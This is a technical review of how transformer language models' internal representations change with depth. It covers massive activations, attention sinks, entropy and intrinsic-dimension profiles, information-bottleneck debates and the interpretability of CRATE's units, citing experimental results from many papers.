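*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to one layer per model, called the Massive Emergence Layer. In Qwen3-4B it is layer 7, for inputs from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens and for tasks from arithmetic to open-ended writing. It is layer 2 in Mistral 7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B. After this layer, the residual connections carry the long vector forward, and its direction is nearly the same for every input.

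The layer's normalization and MLP together produce the massive activation. The normalization before the MLP has unusually large learned gains in some coordinates, and the first token is large in those coordinates. The MLP then amplifies the result. When Shi and colleagues removed the normalization, the massive activation still appeared but was much smaller. When they removed the MLP, it still appeared for some layers and then faded. So other layers can start a massive activation, but this MLP makes it last.

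Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how an MLP can amplify so strongly. For massive tokens, the activation function on the gate changes almost nothing, so a gated MLP's output is quadratic in its input. For the affected coordinates, it is approximately

$$\lambda\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

where $x$ is the normalized input, $s$ is a direction of unit length that these coordinates share, and $\lambda$ is very large. Doubling the part of the input that lies along $s$ makes the output four times as large. Tokens that barely point along $s$ get almost nothing. Late in the network, one or a few blocks write values of similar size but opposite sign, which cancels the massive activation.

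The first token reliably reaches this trigger direction because it can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first, and few tokens did so in other positions. Delimiters reach the trigger direction in a similar way, because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

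*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the trigger further, to a single coordinate of the MLP's input. Once that coordinate is large enough (or small enough, in some models), the MLP's output is massive.

The studies largely agree on where the oversized vector starts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who count attention and MLP blocks separately, place the start for Qwen3 8B in the MLP of layer 7, the same layer that Shi and colleagues identify. For Qwen2.5 7B they find two starting blocks, in layers 4 and 5, so the start is not always confined to a single layer. The Llama results are harder to reconcile. Shi and colleagues place the start at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, but deleting the first layer's MLP output was enough to prevent the oversized vector in the closely related Llama 3 8B. The vector may grow in stages, with Shi and colleagues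 identifying the largest jump. Entropy could then collapse well before that layer, since a token vector 100 times as long as the others is enough to cause it.

### Models trained without massive activations or sinks

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe attention sinks and compression valleys as two aspects of the same phenomenon. Sun, Canziani and colleagues dispute that massive activations are so closely tied to sinks. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, most of them on 100 billion tokens, and changed one design choice at a time.

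| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Each block's output normalized as well as its input | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but with input normalization only for attention's queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
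| A gate on each attention head that depends on the current representation | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training loss taken only from positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The second, third and fourth rows have sinks without very large activations. The last row has far fewer sinks, but its activations are ten times as large. Neither change made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes another intervention, V-scale, which weakens the training signal through attention's value vectors. It suppresses massive activations, but sinks persist.

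If the theorem explains the valley, compression should depend on the long vector, not on the sinks. The valley should shrink in the models with small activations, even where sinks are common, and remain in the last model, where sinks are rare. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report perplexity, sinks and activation size for these models but not matrix entropy, so the prediction is untested there. The size of the largest activation isn't enough to test it, because a value of 92 could still dominate the matrix if the other tokens' vectors are short enough.

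In GPT OSS, a released model, each attention head has a learned parameter that can absorb attention, so the heads don't need a sink token for that purpose. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found massive activations, compression and sinks on the first token. They suggest that the model keeps using the first token to supply a constant vector, which the learned parameter can't do. This fits the finding by Sun, Chen and colleagues that models trained with explicit extra keys and values in attention don't develop massive activations.

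### Mixing, compression and refinement

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues build a broader account on these results, which they call Mix-Compress-Refine. It divides a decoder into three phases:

| Phase | Depth | What they measured | What they infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 0–20% | Attention spreads over many tokens | The model gathers context |
| Compression | 20–85% | The first token is very long, entropy is low, and many heads attend to it | The model stops mixing tokens and keeps only the main content |
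| Refinement | 85–100% | Token lengths become more equal, and heads attend to the current or previous token | The model works out the details of its next prediction |

The boundaries between the phases are approximate. In some models the first phase lasts only one layer, and the other tokens' vectors begin to grow longer at 40–60% of depth, long before the third phase starts.

The attention patterns support part of the account. A head that attends mostly to the first token changes the residual stream very little, because that token's value vector is close to zero, so less information moves between tokens. The number of such heads in the middle layers depends on the text, but the amount of mixing between tokens in the early layers hardly does. The ablation also showed that the attention sinks in Llama 3 8B depend on the massive activation.

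The claim that the middle layers discard redundant content has much weaker support. Its main evidence is low entropy, which the first token can produce alone. Changes in vector length can also explain why entropy recovers in the last layers. There, the other tokens' vectors grow until the first token's vector is less than ten times their length, down from over 1,000 times. This would raise entropy even if the other tokens' directions stayed exactly the same.

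Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also cite task performance. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's vectors did best at 25–75% of depth, while next-token prediction kept improving to the last layer. On multiple-choice questions, larger models improved little until 40–60% of depth and then rose sharply. These results show that different layers suit different tasks, but not that compression is the reason. The ablation doesn't show this either, because it measured entropy, sinks and token length, not embedding quality.

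Shi and colleagues came closer to testing whether the rigid first token helps. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, they zeroed the 10% of coordinates with the largest normalization gains in the first token's input to attention. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose slightly, from 64.43% to 64.91%. Zeroing the entire input cut accuracy to 37.89%. The model evidently needs something from the first token, though perhaps not all of its rigidity. One could test whether compression explains the middle layers' good embeddings by comparing embeddings from two of the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained, one with massive activations and one without.

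## Intrinsic dimension and why it can peak where entropy is lowest

In many decoders, matrix entropy is lowest in the early-to-middle layers, which suggests that representations are most compressed there. Estimates of intrinsic dimension often suggest the opposite, since dimension peaks around those layers in several of the same models. Both results can be correct because the two measures depend on different features of the vectors.

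### Dimension on a curved sheet

Two coordinates, one along the paper and one across it, locate any point on a flat sheet of paper. Rolling the paper into a loose scroll spreads it over three directions in space, so a matrix of points on it would have three large singular values. The same two coordinates still locate every point, so the scroll has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although its rank is 3.

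Researchers estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. If points fill a $d$-dimensional region evenly, the number of them within a distance $r$ of any given point grows in proportion to $r^d$. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The chance that the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ exceeds $m$ is then $m^{-d}$. For example, the second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points on a two-dimensional sheet, but for only about one point in a million in 20 dimensions.

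The logarithm of $\mu$ therefore averages $1/d$, which gives the TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours") estimate for $n$ points:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \mu_i} = \frac{1}{\text{mean of } \log\mu}$$

A mean log ratio of 0.5 gives a dimension of 2, and a mean of 0.05 gives 20. Some researchers fit a line to the distribution of the ratios instead of averaging their logarithms, but the estimate means the same thing.

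TwoNN is a special case of an older maximum-likelihood estimator by Levina and Bickel, which uses $k$ neighbours of each point $x$:

$$\hat{d}(x) = \frac{k-1}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_{k-1})}$$

Here $r_j$ is the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, and the final estimate is the average over all points. A third estimator, GRIDE, compares distances to farther neighbours, such as the 32nd and 64th.

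The choice of neighbours matters because the apparent dimension depends on scale. If the paper in the scroll has a rough surface, points closer together than the height of the bumps differ in all three directions, so the estimate is near 3. At large distances, some of a point's neighbours lie on the next turn of the scroll, which also distorts the estimate. Researchers therefore look for a range of scales over which the estimate stays about the same. Sample size also affects the scale, because neighbours are further apart in a smaller sample.

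All these estimators underestimate the true dimension when it is high, because filling a high-dimensional region takes an enormous number of points. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that this error grows drastically with the true dimension.

### Protein and image transformers

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, measured intrinsic dimension across the layers of two families of transformers. ESM-2 learns to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and Image GPT (iGPT) learns to predict the next pixel of an image. For each protein or image, the researchers averaged the vectors of all its tokens at a layer, then applied TwoNN to the averages from many inputs.

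In ESM-2, intrinsic dimension rose quickly in the first third of the network, to about 20 in the 35-million-parameter model, 25 in the 650-million-parameter model and 32 in the 3-billion-parameter model. It then fell to between 5 and 7 in all three and stayed there for more than half of the layers. Near the end it rose again, almost to its value at the input. Valeriani and colleagues attribute this final rise to the training task, which requires the model to recover specific missing tokens.

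Intrinsic dimension peaked early in the three iGPT models, at about 25, 28 and 32, again increasing with model size. In the two larger models, it fell to about 22 at 40% of the way through the layers, then rose to a second, lower peak near the output. This contraction is much milder than in ESM-2.

To find where each model best represents abstract properties, Valeriani and colleagues measured the share of an input's nearest neighbours that had the same label. For proteins, the label was the superfamily, a group with a common ancestor, and they excluded close relatives. The share rose during the dimension peak, reached about 0.8 on the low plateau and fell to 0.4 in the last hidden layer. For images, the label was the class, and the share was highest at about 40% of depth, where dimension was lowest in the larger models. The maximum was only 0.15 in the smallest model and 0.35 in the largest.

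During training, these models learn to expand their representations before they learn to compress them. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, the early peak in intrinsic dimension appeared within the first 10,000 steps, while the later layers still resembled those of an untrained model. The dimension of the later layers then fell substantially between steps 10,000 and 30,000.

### The peak in language models

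*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) examined five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, each with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The researchers took 20-token sequences from novels, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of texts, and kept only the vector of each sequence's last token, the only token that can draw on the whole sequence. They applied GRIDE to sets of 10,000 such vectors, mostly at a scale of around the 32nd neighbour.

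In four of the five models, dimension began to climb at about layer 6 or 7, and the peak was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, the peak came later, at roughly layers 17 to 23. All five models had another, usually lower, peak near the end. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) reproduces the middle peak with TwoNN on 100-word Wikipedia passages but finds a late peak in only some models.

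The middle peak depends on both training and meaningful text. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of each collection before cutting it into sequences, dimension stayed low in all layers. Untrained models had no peak, and in Pythia the peak grew and sharpened during training. Larger Pythia models also had higher peaks, though not in proportion to their width.

Cheng and colleagues then trained small classifiers on each layer's vectors to see what information the vectors contain. Classifiers for superficial properties, such as sentence length or the presence of a particular word, got worse through the peak. Classifiers for detecting swapped words, reversed clauses or a word that made no sense in context reached their best accuracy, or close to it, within the peak. Classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments also levelled off there.

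This seems to conflict with the results for proteins and images, where abstract properties were clearest after dimension had fallen. Cheng and colleagues point out that the studies used different vectors and different tests of meaning. The different tests could explain much of the conflict. A trained classifier can pick out one informative direction and ignore the rest, so it can detect a property as soon as it is present. A comparison of nearest neighbours detects a property only if it has a large effect on distances. Suppose a layer records the topic of a text along with 20 unrelated properties of similar size. A classifier can find the topic, but the text's nearest neighbours will often be about other topics. If later layers shrink the unrelated properties, more of the neighbours will share the text's topic, even though a classifier could already find it in the earlier layer. The classifiers'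 accuracy generally stayed high after the peak, as this explanation requires.

### Dimension and the quality of predictions

Cheng and colleagues also compared dimension with surprisal, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the actual next word. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, models with an earlier peak tended to predict better (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and surprisal). Models with a higher peak also tended to predict better, but that correlation (−0.46) could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.09). The 15 points are not independent because they come from only five models, and three of them come from OPT, which peaks unusually late.

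By contrast, *Bridging the Dimensional Chasm* (2025) reports a possible negative relationship between a model's intrinsic dimension and how well it generalizes. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues found in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) that, within one model, texts with higher-dimensional token vectors were harder to predict. This last finding is compatible with that of Cheng and colleagues, because a better model may represent every text in more dimensions than a worse one, while each model still uses more dimensions for hard-to-predict texts than for easier ones.

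### Six smaller models and two estimators

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, applied two estimators of intrinsic dimension to six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. He used about 1,800 vectors per layer, taken from all tokens in randomly chosen Wikipedia passages. In every model, dimension rose to a peak in the middle layers and fell towards the output. He calls this an hourglass pattern, though it is widest in the middle. The peaks below exclude the initial vectors, where the maximum-likelihood estimate was inflated.

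| Model | Width | Peak, TwoNN | Peak, maximum likelihood | Last layer, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

With TwoNN, the peak intrinsic dimension is between 19 and 22, even though the models' widths range from 768 to 2,048. The maximum-likelihood estimates are 4 to 8 dimensions higher and increase more clearly with model size. The estimator therefore affects the peak more than the model does, and only values from the same method are comparable.

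The similarity of the TwoNN peaks may also be partly due to the sample size. With 1,800 points and a dimension of 20, the random error would be only about half a dimension if the ratios were independent. But that figure excludes TwoNN's tendency to underestimate high dimensions, which could bring the estimates for models with different true dimensions closer together. Repeating the measurement with ten times as many vectors would show whether the estimates rise.

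*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports a wider range, from 5 to 38 dimensions at widths of 768 to 4,096, with no dependence on model size or number of layers. In all of these studies, the estimated dimension is a small fraction of the width. This is weak evidence that the network itself compresses its input, because the texts themselves may vary in only a few important ways.

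### Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning

The previous studies used ordinary text, proteins or images. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to reduce the input to one of a few answers, so its late layers might discard much of what distinguishes one question from another. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tested this with 9,181 four-choice questions from MMLU. They compared the original models, the same models with up to five solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting), and models they had fine-tuned on such questions.

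In Llama 3 8B, the intrinsic dimension of the last-token vectors rose from 2.5 after the first attention block to a peak around layer 16. The peak was 14 with no examples in the prompt, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. Dimension then fell sharply over the next three layers. After that, it kept declining gradually when the prompt contained examples, but rose again when there were none.

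The way the vectors cluster changed at the same layers. With five examples, the early layers grouped questions closely by subject, such as medicine or physics. In the fine-tuned model, four or five large clusters appeared in the second half of the network. Between layers 20 and 30, these clusters held more than 70% of the questions, and in each cluster over 90% of the questions had the same answer letter.

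Dimension thus falls as the answers separate, but separation alone wouldn't lower it. Near neighbours usually belong to the same cluster, so four widely separated clusters that each vary in 20 directions would still have an estimated dimension of about 20. The points within each cluster must also vary in fewer directions. Dimension also fell in Llama 3 8B with five examples, where a single cluster held 70% of the questions in the last layers and the answers remained mixed. In Llama 2 7B, Doimo and colleagues found a similar change in clustering but no peak in dimension.

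Janapati and Ji (2024) found a different effect of fine-tuning in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*. They used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of last-token vectors from four models on eight datasets, and averaged the estimates over all layers. Fine-tuned models generally had a lower dimension than models given examples in the prompt, including for Llama 3 8B on MMLU. The fine-tuned models were also more accurate on average on every dataset, so higher dimension did not go with better performance. Adding examples to the prompt raised the dimension at first, but it levelled off or fell beyond about 5 to 10 examples.

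Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers chose the examples. Doimo and colleagues drew them from a set of five per subject, so every five-example prompt for a subject contained the same five. Janapati and Ji chose examples at random for each question, which made the prompts more varied and could have raised the intrinsic dimension. The studies also differ in estimator and training, and a comparison of peaks may not match a comparison of averages over all layers.

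### Whether a layer can add dimensions

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the early rise in these profiles can't be a rise in true dimension. Almost every component of a neural network limits how much it can stretch distances, and they prove that a map with such a limit never increases intrinsic dimension. For example, it can't spread a line out into a sheet. True dimension should therefore stay the same or fall at each layer. Yet their estimates for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B increased in the early layers, as did estimates for image classifiers, even within a single class of images.

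The proof applies only if each layer's vectors are a function of the previous layer's vectors. This holds for all the token vectors of a text together, but not for the last token's vector alone, because attention also brings in information from the other tokens. For example, if every prompt ends in the same word, the last-token vectors start out identical, and only attention can make them differ. Some of the early rise in last-token dimension may therefore be real.

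Strictly, however, a language model's vectors have dimension zero at every layer, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length and a finite set of points has dimension zero. The estimators measure the number of directions in which neighbouring points differ at the spacing of the sample. If 100 points are scattered over a strip one metre long and one millimetre wide, neighbours are typically several millimetres apart, almost entirely along the strip, so the estimated dimension is close to 1. If a layer stretches the width to one metre, the estimate rises to about 2, even though the strip was already two-dimensional.

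A peak in estimated dimension can therefore mean that a layer has enlarged existing differences that were too small to affect the distances between neighbours. The peak is still informative about the relative sizes of differences, but it doesn't show that the layer created new information.

### A peak and a valley in the same layers

Rizwan and colleagues describe the work on intrinsic dimension as compatible with the entropy valley. Neither measure changes steadily with depth, but in language models the two often move in opposite directions. Cheng and colleagues found a peak in intrinsic dimension in most of their models, covering roughly 20% to 60% of depth, which overlaps with the low-entropy region in many decoders.

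Intrinsic dimension may peak where entropy is lowest because the two measures usually describe different sets of vectors. Dimension typically describes one vector from each of many texts, while matrix entropy describes the token vectors of a single text, so dimension can rise at a layer where entropy falls.

Viswanathan and colleagues show that this can't be the whole explanation. They applied GRIDE separately to the 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 texts, and dimension still peaked in the early to middle layers of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT-6.7B. In Llama 3 8B, the entropy of a single text's token matrix is close to zero in those layers.

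The effect of shuffling text on dimension depends on which vectors are measured. Shuffling raised the peak for the tokens of a single text, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that it lowered dimension for last tokens. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the rise to the loss of shared meaning, which otherwise keeps a text's tokens in fewer dimensions. A last token, however, has to represent the whole text, and there may be less to represent when the text makes no sense.

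More generally, the trends are opposite because intrinsic dimension depends only on distances between near neighbours, while entropy depends on the overall spread from the origin. Adding the same very long vector to every token pushes entropy towards zero but leaves every distance between tokens unchanged. A single massive token also hardly affects dimension, because it is too far away to be a near neighbour of any other token, and its own two nearest neighbours are almost equally distant from it. In a text of 1,024 tokens, including it changes the TwoNN estimate by about 0.1%.

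A constructed example shows how intrinsic dimension can peak while entropy is at its lowest for the same tokens. The example is a text of 1,001 tokens in which the first token's vector is perpendicular to all the others.

- In an early layer, the first token has length 1. The other 1,000 also have length 1 and lie at random positions along a thin curve that winds equally through ten directions.
- In a middle layer, the first token has length 1,000. The others evenly fill a five-dimensional ball, with an average squared length of 1.
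- In a late layer, the tokens return to the early arrangement.

| Layer | Entropy of all tokens (nats) | Entropy without the first token | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.31 | 2.30 | 1 |
| Middle | 0.01 | 1.61 | 5 |
| Late | 2.31 | 2.30 | 1 |

The intrinsic dimensions are ideal values, and an estimate from 1,000 points would differ slightly. Entropy is lowest in the middle layer, where dimension is highest. The massive token causes most of the drop in entropy, but entropy would still drop somewhat without it, because the curve winds through ten directions and the ball extends in only five. If the curve is slightly thick, the tokens already deviate from it by tiny amounts, and the middle layer only has to enlarge those deviations rather than create new dimensions.

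One could test this account in a real model by computing both measures on the same tokens at every layer, with and without the massive ones. Existing results for the embedding model KaLM suggest that the peak in dimension doesn't depend on the valley in entropy. Rizwan and colleagues found that KaLM's entropy stays nearly constant with depth, yet *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) reports a phase of high dimension in a KaLM model and a Qwen3 embedding model. After that phase, the models' vectors for image captions best match activity in visual areas of the human brain. However, the two studies may have used different versions of KaLM, and they measured different sets of vectors.

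## What a depth profile can and cannot establish about mechanism

Suppose a model's representations do become more compressed from one layer to the next. To conclude that the layers work by compressing, one needs three premises:

1. The measure changes with depth.
2. Learned computation causes the change, and not the architecture, the scale of the vectors, the choice of axes or a few unusual tokens.
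3. The model's behaviour depends on the change.

A depth profile alone supports only the first premise. Each alternative explanation in the second has its own control:

| Alternative explanation | Control | Sign that the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Measure the same model with untrained weights | The trend is already there |
| Scale | Rescale all vectors to the same length | The trend disappears |
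| Axes | Rotate the vectors at random | The trend disappears |
| A few tokens | Leave out tokens with extremely long vectors | The trend disappears |

The rotation control suits the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary in principle, but rotating an MLP's hidden activations would also destroy real sparsity.

Testing the third premise requires changing the measured property and checking whether the model's predictions change. It is hard to change only that property. In Llama 3 8B, deleting the MLP output that lengthens the first token's vector removes the very low entropy, but it also removes the attention sinks. If the predictions got worse, either change could be responsible.

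Other interventions change the measure without changing any prediction. In a ReLU MLP, one can multiply a layer's input weights and biases by 10 and divide its output weights by 10. This makes the hidden activations ten times larger but leaves the block's output unchanged. By choosing a different factor for each layer, one could give the coding rate of the hidden activations any slope, so the model's behaviour can't depend on that slope. This rescaling doesn't affect a count of exact zeros, since multiplying by a positive number neither creates nor removes zeros.

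### Different functions with the same profile

Even if all three premises hold, the profile doesn't identify what the layers compute. For example, three circuits could take the same input, a pair of numbers (x, y), each either 1 or −1. The next layer sets the second coordinate to zero in all three, and sets the first to x in circuit A, y in circuit B, and the product xy in circuit C.

| Input | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit C |
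|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Each circuit turns the four inputs into two copies of (1, 0) and two copies of (−1, 0). In all three circuits, matrix entropy falls from 0.693 nats to zero, the coding rate at a precision of 1 falls from 1.099 to 0.549 nats, and the share of nonzero coordinates falls from 100% to 50%. But A passes on the first number, B passes on the second, and C computes whether the two are equal.

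These measures depend on which vectors occur at a layer, not on which input produced each one. Reassigning the vectors among the inputs changes the function the layer computes but not the profile. Finding out what a layer computes requires relating its vectors to the inputs, for example by training a classifier on the vectors or by changing one part of the input and tracking the effect.

Some compression also follows from the task itself. A model that sorts millions of pictures into ten classes needs only ten distinct outputs, whatever algorithm it uses, so compression near the end of such a model is weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

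### The information-bottleneck dispute

Researchers have already had a version of this argument, about compression during training. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured the mutual information between a network's input $X$ and the activity $T$ of a layer:

$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X \mid T)$$

$H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the input, and $H(X \mid T)$ is the uncertainty that remains after observing the layer's activity. Their networks had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so $H(X)$ is 12 bits. A layer that gives every input its own vector carries all 12 bits, while one that merges the inputs in pairs carries 11.

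The networks were small, with layers of 12 units down to 2, and used the tanh activation function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated activations in the same bin as identical. They found that the layers gained information about the correct label in a short first phase of training, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. The researchers attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small random samples of the data. They believed the compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

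Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the compression phase with the original code. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression phase disappeared, and information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, using a different estimator.

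They traced the difference to the bins with a model of a single unit that computes $\tanh(wX)$ from a normally distributed input. With 30 bins, its mutual information depends on the weight $w$ as follows:

| Weight | Where the activations fall | Binned information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Nearly all in the two central bins | 1.0 bit |
| 1 | Spread over all 30 bins | About 4.9 bits |
| 100 | Nearly all in the two outermost bins | About 1.15 bits |

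Weights usually grow during training, so a tanh unit first appears to gain information and then to lose it. But tanh is one-to-one, so the exact input can be recovered from the exact activation at any of these weights. The true mutual information is infinite in all three rows. The apparent loss comes from the bins used in the analysis, not from the network. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep spreading over more bins as the weight grows.

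Saxe and colleagues also found that networks trained on all the data at once compressed just as much as networks trained on random batches. Linear networks generalized well without compressing, and tanh networks trained on too little data overfitted while they compressed. So compression was neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new data.

In one of their experiments, a linear network received 100 inputs, of which only 30 were relevant to the task. During training, information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, but information about the input as a whole showed no compression. A flat or rising profile of total information therefore doesn't rule out that layers discard irrelevant information.

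### Compression as clustering

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that with a finite set of inputs and a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, almost any choice of weights gives every input its own vector. The true information therefore stays at 12 bits throughout training, so the published curves, which used the binned measure, could not show changes in it.

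One study added random noise to every hidden unit, both in training and in use, so that the networks could lose information. With a small amount of noise, a network for handwritten digits made about 50 errors on 10,000 images, about the same as without noise. In the noisy version of the original tanh network, information about the input fell when the vectors of inputs from the same class moved close together. Once two vectors are closer than the size of the noise, one can no longer tell reliably which input produced which vector.

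The binned measure also falls when vectors cluster, because they then occupy fewer bins. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the change measured in the earlier experiments was real but mislabeled. They also correct part of the objection from Saxe and colleagues. In their experiments, a linear network and a small network with leaky ReLU, which has no flat region, both compressed, so saturation is not the only cause of clustering.

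They tested the third premise most directly by adding a penalty that pushed each weight matrix towards perpendicular rows of length 1, which almost completely removed the compression. The network with the penalty reached 98% accuracy on new data. The network that compressed reached 97%, and its test loss started to rise late in training. They conclude only that compression and generalization "may not be causally related", and a comparison of two small networks can't support a stronger claim.

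The choice of noise matters for the coding rate too. If vectors come from a Gaussian cloud centred on the origin with covariance $\Sigma$, and one adds independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each coordinate, the mutual information between the clean and noisy vectors is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{\Sigma}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The coding rate $R(Z)$ is the same expression, with $ZZ^\top/N$ as the covariance and $\varepsilon^2/d$ as the noise variance. It estimates how much information about the vectors would remain after adding noise of a fixed size. CRATE adds no such noise when it runs, so the precision $\varepsilon$ has the same role as the bins.

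Saxe and colleagues point out that networks with identical outputs can differ on a measure of this kind. For example, suppose a linear unit multiplies a normally distributed input of variance 1 by $w$, and the next layer divides by $w$. The network computes the same function whether $w$ is 1 or 10. But if the measure adds noise of variance 1 to the unit's output, the information that output carries about the input is 0.347 nats for $w = 1$ and 2.308 nats for $w = 10$.

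A depth profile of true mutual information would be flat or falling even if the network had learned nothing, because no layer can restore a distinction that earlier layers destroyed. Binned information isn't guaranteed to follow this pattern, because its value depends on how each layer spreads its vectors.

### Sparse units and interpretable units

Sparsity limits how often a unit fires, but not the variety of inputs that trigger it. A unit that fires on one token in a thousand could still fire on dates, French verbs and closing brackets. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Sparsity therefore doesn't guarantee that a unit stands for one recognizable thing, though that possibility is why sparsity appeals to some researchers.

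In *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024), Bai and Ma tested whether CRATE's units are easier to interpret than those of a standard model. They trained CRATE and GPT-2 models with 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 layers on the same text. They gave CRATE's sparse-coding block four times as many units as the stream has coordinates, to match GPT-2's MLP.

They scored each unit automatically. One language model read passages in which the unit fired and wrote an explanation of what triggers it. A second model used the explanation to predict the unit's activations on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, multiplied by 100. The table gives the average score for each layer of the six-layer models on one version of the test, which mixes passages that strongly activate the unit with random ones. The last two columns repeat the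 test with a 70-billion-parameter predictor instead of a 7-billion-parameter one.

| Layer | CRATE, 7B predictor | GPT-2, 7B predictor | CRATE, 70B predictor | GPT-2, 70B predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 13.7 | 10.1 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 0.6 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

CRATE scores higher in the four middle layers and GPT-2 in the first and last. CRATE's scores are steadier, but they don't improve with depth, and the first layer has the highest score in both models. Bai and Ma leave the last layer of the six- and twelve-layer models out of their averages because they consider it biased towards the training task. The omission slightly favours CRATE in the six-layer comparison.

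Averaged over layers, CRATE scores higher than GPT-2 in every model with at least two layers, but the margin varies widely. In the 12-layer models, CRATE scores 6.8 against GPT-2's 6.3 on this test, and 5.1 against 2.7 when all the test passages are random. In the one-layer models, GPT-2 scores much higher, at 8.8 against 3.9. All of these scores are low, since a correlation of 0.07 means the explanation accounts for about half a percent of the variation in a unit's activity.

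Sparsity does not explain CRATE's advantage, because its scored activations are less sparse than GPT-2's. Bai and Ma reply that the two counts aren't equivalent, because CRATE's sparse activations are the model's actual representation, while a standard transformer adds its MLP output to a dense stream. But in this version of CRATE, each layer multiplies the sparse activations by the dictionary $D$ before passing them on, so the next layer also receives a dense vector.

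Sparsity was measured directly across the layers of the same models. After 1.6 billion training tokens, the share of active units in CRATE fell from layer to layer, as its designers intended. This trend had faded after 16 and 160 billion tokens. GPT-2 showed no such trend at any stage. Bai and Ma suggest that CRATE overfits when it is trained on so much text. That explanation is odd because more text normally reduces overfitting and the model's loss was still falling. Alternatively, the trend may never have been important for predicting the next token, and training may have gradually overridden it.

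Bai and Ma also used a sparse autoencoder to make activations sparser after training. This small network learns to reproduce a model's vectors through a much wider hidden layer, in which only a few units are active at a time. Researchers call these units latents and hope each one corresponds to a single concept. Across the six layers of their three smallest CRATE models, the latents scored 1.7 points lower on average than CRATE's own units on the test in the table. On a test with much shorter passages, the latents scored 5.8 points higher. So whether the extra sparsity made the units more interpretable depended on passage length.

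### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

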